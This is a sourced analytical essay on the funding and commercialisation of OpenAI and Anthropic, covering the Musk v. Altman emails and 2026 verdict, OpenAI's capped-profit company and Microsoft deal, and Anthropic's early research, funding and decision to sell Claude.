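OpenAI says its need for compute forced the change in these years, and the emails support much of this. Sutskever made the technical argument for bigger clusters before the talks about forming a company began, and Musk, Karpathy and Brockman all accepted that donations would not keep up with Google. Musk's statements are especially useful evidence because they conflict with his lawsuit. He told Brockman that when donors "see the $10B they're going to run to the hills".

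The documents also show motives that have little to do with compute. In November 2017, Brockman ranked the options for himself and Sutskever: first a public benefit corporation with an appropriate control structure, second a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and third quitting to do their own thing. If compute had been the only problem, a well-funded charity should have done just as well as a company. One innocent explanation is that a company could pay its staff in shares. Two months later, Brockman told Musk that people were leaving OpenAI almost entirely because of pay.

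Other entries are harder to explain that way. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in a September 2017 entry, written during the negotiations with Musk, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". Sherwood News dates the entry to August 2018, which can hardly be right, since Musk had left by then. In November Brockman added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

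Musk's lawyers used the journal heavily when Brockman testified in May 2026. He said his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit. Sutskever put his own stake at about $7 billion. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he said he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, so he probably did not join for the money.

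An email of 20 September 2017 is better evidence of what people wanted that year than the value of the shares in 2026. In it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions", and said this was why they had not pushed back earlier on Musk's demand for control. They were admitting a mistake, and they wrote the email years before there was a lawsuit that might have influenced their account.

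Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, but Brockman wrote in his journal that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". ("B-corp" was the founders' name for a public benefit corporation.) He thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the charity without Musk. OpenAI says that he and Sutskever refused the commitment for this reason, and Brockman testified that he never gave Musk one (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). Zilis had nevertheless told Musk in September that both men would like to continue with the nonprofit, and Altman had written that he remained enthusiastic about it.

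Both sides quoted selectively. According to Musk's filing, he insisted in 2017 that OpenAI stay "essentially" philanthropic, but according to the call notes, he wanted to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI's post includes those words, which the filing left out, but omits Brockman's question about $1 billion. Musk also had interests of his own. OpenAI says he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and Altman testified that when the founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said maybe it should pass to his children.

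The need for compute seems to best explain why all the founders were willing to look for investors. It doesn't explain why the talks with Musk failed, because the participants agreed about the money and fought over control. Personal gain clearly had some influence on Brockman and, by his own admission, on Sutskever. The extent of that influence is impossible to measure, partly because the shares that could make the founders rich were also the obvious way to compete with Google for recruits.

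### What the 2026 verdict settled

Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for its intended purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

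OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts came without conditions and that he had supported a for-profit himself. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that the law was also against Musk. A donor generally cannot sue a charity for changing course unless it lied to get the money.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have rejected its finding. She accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

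A claim of breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. The emails help explain the finding, because they show that Zilis told Musk about the capped-profit plan in March and April 2018, and that Altman sent him the announcement of the new company before publishing it in March 2019. Musk's lawyers had argued for a later timeline, emphasizing Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI in 2023.

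The verdict form shows that jurors answered only questions about the time limit for suing, The Decoder (2026) reported. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether anyone broke it, or whether OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for compute. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

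OpenAI's lead lawyer nevertheless said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and the only question was when. He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In March 2025, when the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up".

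## OpenAI's capped-profit company and its first product, 2019 to 2020

Altman was working on the capped-profit idea in March 2018. It became a term sheet for investors that August and a registered partnership, OpenAI LP, in September. OpenAI announced the company on 11 March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). Most of the staff moved into it, about 100 people in all. The company had investors but no product, and its leaders did not expect to need one soon.

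### How the partnership worked

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners share the profits without running it. The original charity, which OpenAI now called OpenAI Nonprofit, was the general partner. Investors and employees were the limited partners. They all signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

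The charity's board controlled the company. In March 2019, three of its members worked at OpenAI (Brockman, Sutskever and Altman) and five didn't (Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley). Only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the company at any one time. Members with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to make payouts to investors or staff.

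Hoffman's position was a little awkward because his charitable foundation was one of the first investors, along with the venture firm Khosla Ventures. The foundation's gains would presumably have gone to charity, so the investment may not have counted as a personal stake.

OpenAI could spend everything it earned on more research and had no duty to pay out any profit. If the board chose to pay out, investors and employees would receive their shares of the profit up to a fixed cap, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the August 2018 term sheet, in which OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it might never make a profit.

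OpenAI gave employees what it called "startup-like equity", a capped claim on future profits. This addressed a problem Brockman had reported in early 2018, that people were leaving almost entirely because of pay. Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he did not plan to take any equity, because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI.

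### Why OpenAI said it needed a new kind of company

OpenAI wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, attracting and keeping talented people, and building AI supercomputers. It had decided to grow much faster than it had planned in 2015 because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power.

In its court claims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) says that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from mid-2018. Another increase of that size, at the same prices, would have raised the cost of a final training run from about $2 million for GPT-3 to $34 billion. GPT-4's run actually cost about $40 million. But OpenAI had itself measured the growth in training compute in 2018, so it had reasonable grounds to expect costs in the billions.

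OpenAI also wrote that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Raising money alone does not seem to have required a new structure, since a public benefit corporation, Brockman's first choice in 2017, could have sold shares to the same investors and paid staff in the same way. But it would have lacked a cap on returns and a rule that the mission outranks the owners. OpenAI wanted investors because it needed compute, but the unusual structure looks more like an attempt to keep some of the charity's limits after they invested.

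### Whether a 100-times cap limits anything

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any further profit on that stake would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the same example on the day of the announcement and suggested that a multiplier of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals. The table compares the 100-times cap with a 20-times cap.

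| Total profit on a $10 million stake | Investor's share, 100-times cap | Nonprofit's share, 100-times cap | Investor's share, 20-times cap | Nonprofit's share, 20-times cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $200 million | $300 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $200 million | $800 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $200 million | $9.8 billion |

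Very few investments do well enough to reach the cap OpenAI chose, which was 100 times the money invested. DeepMind's early backers made about 50 times their money when Google bought it, so such a cap would not have reduced their returns.

Vice mocked the caps as "extremely modest" and noted that it was unclear how OpenAI's technology would earn such returns. The technology news site GeekWire found a July 2019 email in which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues that nine in ten listed companies were smaller than the cap, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Microsoft was about to invest under a cap, so Hood would have had reason to complain if it had been tight.

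OpenAI's main defence was that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. It also expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, and seems to have done so. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post on how the terms worked, Altman said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to single digits, apparently for new investors.

OpenAI staff also responded to other complaints. Sutskever wrote on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without "massively increasing our compute investment". That is a reason to seek investors, but it does not explain promising them a hundredfold return. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch that the people in charge had worked together for a while and had discussed the change with everyone involved for more than a year.

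The main defence of the profit cap is sound if OpenAI builds AGI and AGI earns trillions of dollars, because the first investors would then take a small part of the total and the nonprofit would get most of it. If OpenAI only became a very successful software company, investors' returns might never reach the cap. The cap also did little to reduce commercial pressure in the meantime, because an investor who can make 100 times their money wants early profits about as much as one with no cap.

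The day after the announcement, the researcher Alex Irpan wrote in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that people who gave AGI a serious chance of arriving soon mostly accepted the new company as a necessary evil. Many critics thought OpenAI did not believe its own argument for the company and was using it as cover for the need to stay solvent. Irpan, who then put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 10%, cautiously accepted the company but listed some of the critics' questions, including what would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap to 1,000 times. OpenAI removed the caps altogether in 2025, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports.

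### Investors before customers

When OpenAI announced OpenAI LP in March 2019, it wrote that its daily work would stay the same and that it could create the most value by focusing on "new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to pay investors "only once we've created safe AGI".

From March 2019 to June 2020, OpenAI used investors' money to train models almost entirely for research. On paper, the investors had agreed that this could continue indefinitely. OpenAI's need for capital did not immediately force it to find customers, but it brought in investors who would eventually want a return.

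### Why Microsoft invested

OpenAI had already found that there was a limit to how much compute a cloud company would provide for publicity alone. Less than a year after OpenAI's 2016 deal with Microsoft, Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for far more. OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips for its Dota 2 project. Microsoft's cloud executives calculated the cost and refused. One of them, Jason Zander, wrote that the attention would help Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, but that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI went to Google instead.

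By January 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, was complaining that OpenAI treated his company like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". These emails support OpenAI's case better than most of its own statements. A charity could get tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute in return for goodwill, but the supplier wanted more than goodwill for larger amounts.

Microsoft changed its mind largely because of Google. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked at the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. Nadella forwarded the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), to Hood to explain why he wanted the deal. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI.

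That month, Scott and Hood told Microsoft's board that the company lacked experience and talent, and that building its own programme would be slow and risky. According to GeekWire's report on Scott's 2026 testimony, Microsoft also wanted a customer whose heavy use of Azure would show what the company needed to build, an advantage Google already had.

Microsoft also wanted the right to sell what OpenAI made. OpenAI could have met the first two needs without selling a model, because training runs alone would have tested Azure and Microsoft's engineers could have learned from them.

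### What the billion dollars bought

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the $1 billion investment on 22 July 2019. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two agreed to develop supercomputing technology together. In OpenAI's announcement (2019), Brockman wrote that the most obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing it to market. Microsoft would deal with customers while OpenAI continued its research.

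Microsoft also got an option to invest a second billion dollars. The first agreements gave it no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), which covers Nadella's testimony. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return on the investment.

It is still unclear how much of the $1 billion was cloud credit. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that neither company had explained the exact nature of the investment. In October 2019 Altman described it as "cash" and denied that it was merely credit for Azure, according to Vanian's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019). But The Information's *Free Rent*, which draws on internal data, reports that the deal included a lot of Azure credits. OpenAI had produced barely any revenue for Azure because it could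 rent the servers practically for free.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI had received only cash and spent much of it on Azure, it should have appeared in the data as a large paying customer. The credits may have been part of the original package or added under later terms. In either case, OpenAI had agreed to use only Azure, so much of what it gained was computing time on Microsoft's machines.

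The deal also gave Microsoft an effective veto over some decisions at OpenAI LP. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, cited by GeekWire, changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution were "Major Decisions" that needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by their contributions. Microsoft had made 85% of those contributions.

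Four months earlier, OpenAI had written that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety. Under the terms in the memo, such a merger would now have needed Microsoft's consent, so the nonprofit could no longer decide alone whether to carry out one of its main safety commitments. The veto may have had little practical effect, since a Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had never refused a request for approval.

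The 85% figure also implies that if Microsoft's full $1 billion counted, OpenAI LP's other partners had together contributed about $176 million. Scott had learned at a dinner with Altman in 2018 that OpenAI was trying to raise $500 million. It seems to have fallen well short of that before Microsoft joined, even though it offered investors a possible hundredfold return. It still raised more this way than donors ever gave the charity.

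### GPT-3 and the programming interface

Within six months of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built their first AI supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers exclusively for OpenAI, according to the technology blog TechTalks.

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI released its first commercial product, a programming interface to models in the GPT-3 family. A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers, which run the model and return its continuation of the text, so the customer never receives the model itself. A few examples in the text can be enough to show the model what to do, so customers can use the same interface for many tasks, such as translating text or judging its tone.

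The release started as a private test that was free for the first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). The first users included Reddit, Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute.

OpenAI had built a product less than a year after Brockman explained why it wouldn't. In a Q&A about the release, OpenAI (2020) called commercial products "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". It also wanted to see what problems came up when people used AI systems in the real world, so that it could deploy later ones safely.

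OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an interface instead of publishing the model for anyone to download. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations except bigger companies could have used them without the interface. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the interface, which it could not do once people had downloaded the model.

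### Which reasons needed paying customers

Of the reasons for commercial deployment, earning revenue is the only one that a company by definition cannot meet by training models only for research. It is less clear whether OpenAI needed the revenue in 2020. GPT-3's final training run cost $2 million. If that run took up the same share of research compute that Denain and Wu later found at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, the research behind GPT-3 cost between $9 million and $21 million. Donors could have covered that, although they would have struggled to buy the supercomputer.

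The interface at first brought in little compared with what investors were offering. By the time The Information examined the Azure data, OpenAI had earned tens of millions of dollars by selling access to its models. In October 2020 Altman texted Musk that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". He thought Microsoft was the best source of those billions and did not mention customers. The product may have mattered more for showing investors that OpenAI could eventually earn money, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

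Selling access to GPT-3 gave OpenAI more control over misuse than publishing the model would have. OpenAI had released its previous language model, GPT-2, in stages during 2019, watching for misuse before it published the full version. With GPT-3, it reviewed each customer's application before launch and banned uses such as spam, harassment and fake grassroots campaigns. But keeping the model for its own researchers would have left even less misuse to worry about, so limiting misuse was a reason to sell access only if OpenAI had already decided to release GPT-3 in some form.

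OpenAI's controls also didn't cover every user. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020), and Altman told Musk that Microsoft had received a copy. OpenAI could cut off a customer of the interface within minutes, but it presumably had to rely on a contract to limit what Microsoft did.

Learning from real use is a better safety argument for having customers. Researchers testing a model in a laboratory are unlikely to think of everything that thousands of strangers will try, but those strangers don't have to pay. OpenAI was already giving free access to a small number of academics, who studied how people might misuse the model, and it had tens of thousands of applications for that programme. A research-only developer could have run a larger version of the programme. It would have learned less about how a business behaves when its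 income depends on the model, but that knowledge is most useful to a developer that plans to sell.

Research-only training could not have led to wider use, which needs some form of release. Small firms could not run GPT-3 themselves, but they could use it through the interface. Offering the interface didn't require a capped-profit company, because American charities can charge for their services. OpenAI Nonprofit could have offered it at a price that covered its running costs, but could not have offered Microsoft a share of the profits.

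## Anthropic's first two years without a product, 2021 to 2022

In late 2020, while OpenAI was signing up its first customers for GPT-3, its vice president for research, Dario Amodei, resigned with six senior colleagues. The group, which included several people who had built GPT-3, founded Anthropic early the next year. For most of the next two years the company raised money, trained large models and sold nothing. That period is the closest real example of a well-funded safety laboratory training models only for research.

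### Why the founders left OpenAI

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the founders wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and safety. Dario Amodei described the bet as "scaling plus safety". The group expected that making models bigger would be a large part of the path to AGI, and wanted to do safety research with that in mind. They had been doing this at OpenAI, but wanted an organisation that made all its decisions around that approach.

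Others describe a falling-out. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 Time profile, one person who spoke with Amodei in 2020 said Amodei distrusted Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Amodei told Perrigo that "it all comes down to trust" among co-founders, but declined to comment when asked whether he had distrusted people at OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei.

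These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since people who distrust their managers are likely to want an organisation of their own. None of the accounts describes the founders as objecting to selling AI as such. They had led the work on GPT-3, which became OpenAI's first product, so their departure is weak evidence that they wanted a laboratory without customers.

### Why Anthropic was never a charity

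The founders registered Anthropic in Delaware as a public benefit corporation. Daniela Amodei said they had researched the options and chosen this structure mainly because it was the most flexible. It let the company concentrate on research at first and sell products "down the road for revenue purposes if we want to". She also valued the legal protection it gave against complaints from shareholders.

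In that part of the interview, she compared this structure with an ordinary company and did not discuss charities. But the founders had seen the drawbacks of a charity at OpenAI, which had to set up a subsidiary company before it could sell shares.

She explained the legal protection by imagining that Anthropic had built a language model it thought was unsafe. A shareholder in an ordinary company could object that the model should be earning money, but a public benefit corporation could reply that it wanted to do more safety research first. Anthropic was holding back a real model within months of this interview. The law allowed that choice but did not require it. Dario Amodei thought the structure mattered more as a way to tell investors and employees what to expect.

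The public purpose in Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, as quoted by Willison (2026), was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replaced the last part with "the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, has nearly the same wording. The purpose covers developing AI, whether or not anyone buys it. A laboratory that only studied other developers' models might not have met it.

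### The first two funding rounds

Anthropic raised $704 million before it had a product.

| Round | Amount | Led by | Stated use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | Research, and prototypes of "reliable and steerable AI systems" |
| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | Large-scale equipment for experiments on the safety of big models |

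Anthropic's first round, $124 million, nearly matched the roughly $135 million that OpenAI's charity received from donors in just over eight years. The backers in 2021 included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Tallinn, who had also been an early investor in DeepMind. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine OpenAI employees had joined the Amodeis by that June.

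Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in Anthropic through FTX, according to Perrigo. That was 86% of the second round and 71% of everything the company had raised. Elon Musk had complained in 2017 that he was supplying about 70% of OpenAI's cash, so both labs relied on one wealthy backer for a similar share of their funding.

Whether a lab had raised money through donations or shares affected what happened when a wealthy backer dropped out. When Musk stopped giving, OpenAI's nonprofit needed another donor. Anthropic had sold shares, so when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, FTX's creditors inherited a stake in Anthropic that they could sell to other investors, and Anthropic seems to have kept the cash. Charities that depended on FTX-linked grants fared worse.

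In public, Anthropic promised investors very little about products. When it announced its first round, Anthropic (2021) said it wanted to make research advances and then deploy the resulting systems "in a way that benefits people". Dario Amodei said he expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". A year later, when the company announced its second round, he said it was gradually assembling the pieces for "usable, integrated AI systems". Neither announcement gave a date for a product or mentioned revenue, though investors may have heard more in private.

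Many of these investors probably cared about more than profit. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took catastrophic risks from AI seriously early on. Daniela Amodei said investors found the public benefit structure attractive. They still received shares, which gave them a claim on any future earnings.

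### Training large models to study them

Shaya Zarkesh writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, so this account is second-hand. If the founders had doubts, they settled them quickly, because Anthropic was already promising "large-scale AI systems" in its 2021 announcement. By March 2022, Daniela Amodei was calling capabilities the "central pillar" of the company's research, with safety work accompanying every project.

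Dario Amodei compared large models to a computing cluster or an office, something Anthropic needed before it could do the work it cared about. He thought the company should build models "reasonably close to state of the art" without racing ahead of other developers or stirring up excitement.

The founders wanted large models because some behaviour does not appear in small ones. As a model grows, it gets steadily better at predicting the next word, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Amodei gave the example of adding three-digit numbers, which a model with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) always got wrong and one with 100 billion got right 70% to 80% of the time. If dangerous abilities could appear in the same way, researchers with only small models would not anticipate them.

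The alignment papers, which studied how to make models behave as people want, used models of up to 52 billion parameters. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell and colleagues put sample conversations with a helpful and honest assistant before each user's question. This improved the answers, especially for larger models.

In April 2022 Bai and colleagues moved on to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People talked to a model and picked the better of two replies. The researchers trained a second model to predict those choices, then trained the first to produce replies the second scored highly. After this training, small models did worse on standard language tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. This result is good evidence for Anthropic's strategy, because researchers with only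 small models might have concluded that making a model safer also makes it less useful.

That August, Ganguli and colleagues published nearly 39,000 attempts by paid testers to get harmful answers out of models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback, but size made little difference for the other kinds. In December, Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. AI feedback then replaces most of the human judgments about harm.

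The interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, often needed much less compute. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues analyzed models with at most two layers. They found components called induction heads, which look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it. In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that induction heads formed early in training, at about the time the models became better at learning from examples in their prompts. They had causal evidence for this link in small models but only correlational evidence in larger ones. That September Elhage and colleagues used toy networks to show how a model can store more concepts than it has neurons, which helps explain why single neurons are hard to interpret.

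This was a lot of research for about 40 people to produce in a short time, but it is unclear how much of it needed a frontier budget. The largest model in these papers had less than a third as many parameters as GPT-3, whose final training run cost about $2 million, and the toy networks would have cost almost nothing.

The research also had commercial uses from the start. Training with human feedback makes a chatbot safer and easier to sell, and Anthropic published its methods along with a dataset that other developers could use. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that people in the field disagree about whether such work is "really" safety research. The company argues that it is, because later safety methods were built on it. Anthropic generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field, but the research it did publish could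 still help competitors win customers.

### Holding back Claude

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo says the company finished it that summer. Both could be right if the later date includes the work of turning a trained model into a chatbot. The team was in awe of Claude, and Amodei thought it far more powerful than anything he had seen. Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile in Open magazine, describes employees debating on Slack whether to release it. Some feared that a release would lead other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei decided to keep Claude inside the company.

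Every direct explanation of the decision came after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized using Claude for safety research. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo he had wanted to avoid setting off a race. He said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said an arms race would not have left enough time to build the systems safely.

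This explanation matches what Amodei said beforehand, which makes it less likely that he improved his motives in hindsight. In March 2022, before he had any missed opportunity to justify, he was already arguing that Anthropic should not race ahead or create hype. Waiting was also much easier because Anthropic had just raised $580 million and did not need revenue from Claude that summer. Nobody yet knew how popular a chatbot would be.

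OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, about three months after Amodei's decision. Perrigo thinks the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said in 2026 that the delay was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the public would have taken to Claude as it did to ChatGPT, which is plausible but impossible to check. The delay did not ruin the company, which listed its shares in November 2026. Nolan put its value at around $1 trillion later that month.

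Amodei believes the world "gained a few months" because Anthropic held back Claude. Given the dates, the gain was at most about three months, and there was a gain only if releasing Claude would have started the same race that OpenAI's release did. He has compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. Anthropic could hold back its own model but could not make OpenAI do the same.

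Once ChatGPT was out, keeping Claude private could do little to slow anyone down. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. By then the software company Notion, the question site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude for months, according to Singh, so the period without outside users ended around the end of 2022. The case for selling Claude also came to include other arguments.

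FTX, Anthropic's largest backer, collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT appeared. The collapse meant Anthropic could no longer expect money from FTX, and ChatGPT's release removed its main stated reason for keeping Claude private. In its published explanation for releasing Claude, Anthropic mentions only the competition. The founders very likely also thought about who would pay for the next model, but no public record shows how much that influenced them.

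### How long the money could have lasted

By the end of 2022, Anthropic had shown that, at the prices of the time, a safety-motivated developer could hire excellent researchers, train a frontier model and publish useful work without customers or revenue.

Anthropic could not have continued this way for long on the same money. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to the Epoch AI estimate, though part of that went to serving customers. At that rate, the $704 million from both rounds would have lasted less than twenty months, with nothing left for salaries. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, released in March 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. One of the $1 billion models he expected next would have cost more than both rounds had raised.

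It is harder to know whether donors would have paid for the first two years. Apart from FTX's $500 million, Anthropic raised $204 million, about one and a half times what OpenAI's charity received in gifts. Tallinn and Moskovitz might have donated some of that. Bankman-Fried's money is weak evidence of what philanthropists will pay, because he is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud and FTX's bankruptcy estate has had to repay the people he defrauded. If Anthropic had relied on donations, its employees would also have had to work without shares.

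Anthropic's investors had agreed to wait for a product, but not to go without one forever. OpenAI's capped-profit company released its first product fifteen months after the company was announced. Anthropic introduced Claude to the public in March 2023, twenty-two months after announcing its first funding round.

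## Anthropic's decision to sell Claude, 2023 to 2024

On 8 March 2023 Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, an essay explaining its strategy and why the company existed, and on 14 March it put Claude on sale. The essay gives no financial reason for selling Claude. A financial reason does appear in a pitch to investors that the press reported in April. Anthropic also came to argue that a successful company could pull its rivals towards safety.

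### What Anthropic told the public

In the essay, Anthropic called the need to do safety research on frontier models "a major reason" for its existence. It thought the most serious problems might arise only in systems with nearly human-level abilities. Some safety methods, including Constitutional AI and debate, also work only on large models. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. Researchers need to know how such methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, experiments on small ones are unlikely to convince anyone of the danger.

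According to a footnote, Anthropic thought it had to build its own model rather than rent access to someone else's, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all need more access than an API gives.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up "the deployment of dangerous technologies", but that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. The company called this a balancing act and gave no rule for deciding when to release a model.

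Anthropic came close to arguing for having customers in two passages. It wanted to know how to build new safety research into real systems quickly. It also suggested that other developers might invest more in such research if it made models more valuable to people.

The launch was more plainly commercial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) offered a "state-of-the-art" model called Claude and a cheaper, faster one called Claude Instant. Customers could request access through a chat window or a programming interface. Notion was using Claude in its writing assistant, Quora was using it in a chat app, and a legal company called Robin AI was using it to suggest new wording for contracts. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day.

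### What it told investors

In early April, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck for Anthropic's next funding round. The company hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned a "frontier model", provisionally named Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the best AI at the time and would require spending $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". It believed that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

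Anthropic expected costs to keep climbing. In a footnote to its March essay, it guessed that the compute used for the largest models would grow about 1,000-fold over five years. If chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, as it has since 2023, the cost of that compute would rise about 136-fold. GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, so its 2028 successor would cost about $5.4 billion.

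Pitch decks are meant to persuade, so this one is only weak evidence of what the founders believed about the market. It is better evidence of what they thought investors wanted to hear, which was that Anthropic could sell to much of the economy and might gain a lasting lead, neither of which is in the essay.

### The argument in four steps

Anthropic did not set out its whole case for selling in one place that spring. Put together from the essay, the pitch and later statements, it runs roughly like this:

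1. Important safety research needs frontier models.
2. Frontier models cost more than donors will give.
3. Investors have enough money, but they fund companies that can sell something.
4. A company that sells successfully can also influence its rivals and governments.

People can accept part of this argument and still reject commercial deployment. The need for frontier models, which many safety researchers dispute, is a reason to train them but not necessarily to sell them. Anthropic trained one in 2022 without releasing it.

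The shortage of donations was a reason to find other funding, but customers were only one possible source. In the essay, Anthropic argued that spending on training had plenty of room to grow because it was still far below the cost of "big science" projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. Governments paid for both of those projects. The essay calls for public and private support for safety research but doesn't discuss whether a government might pay to train the models.

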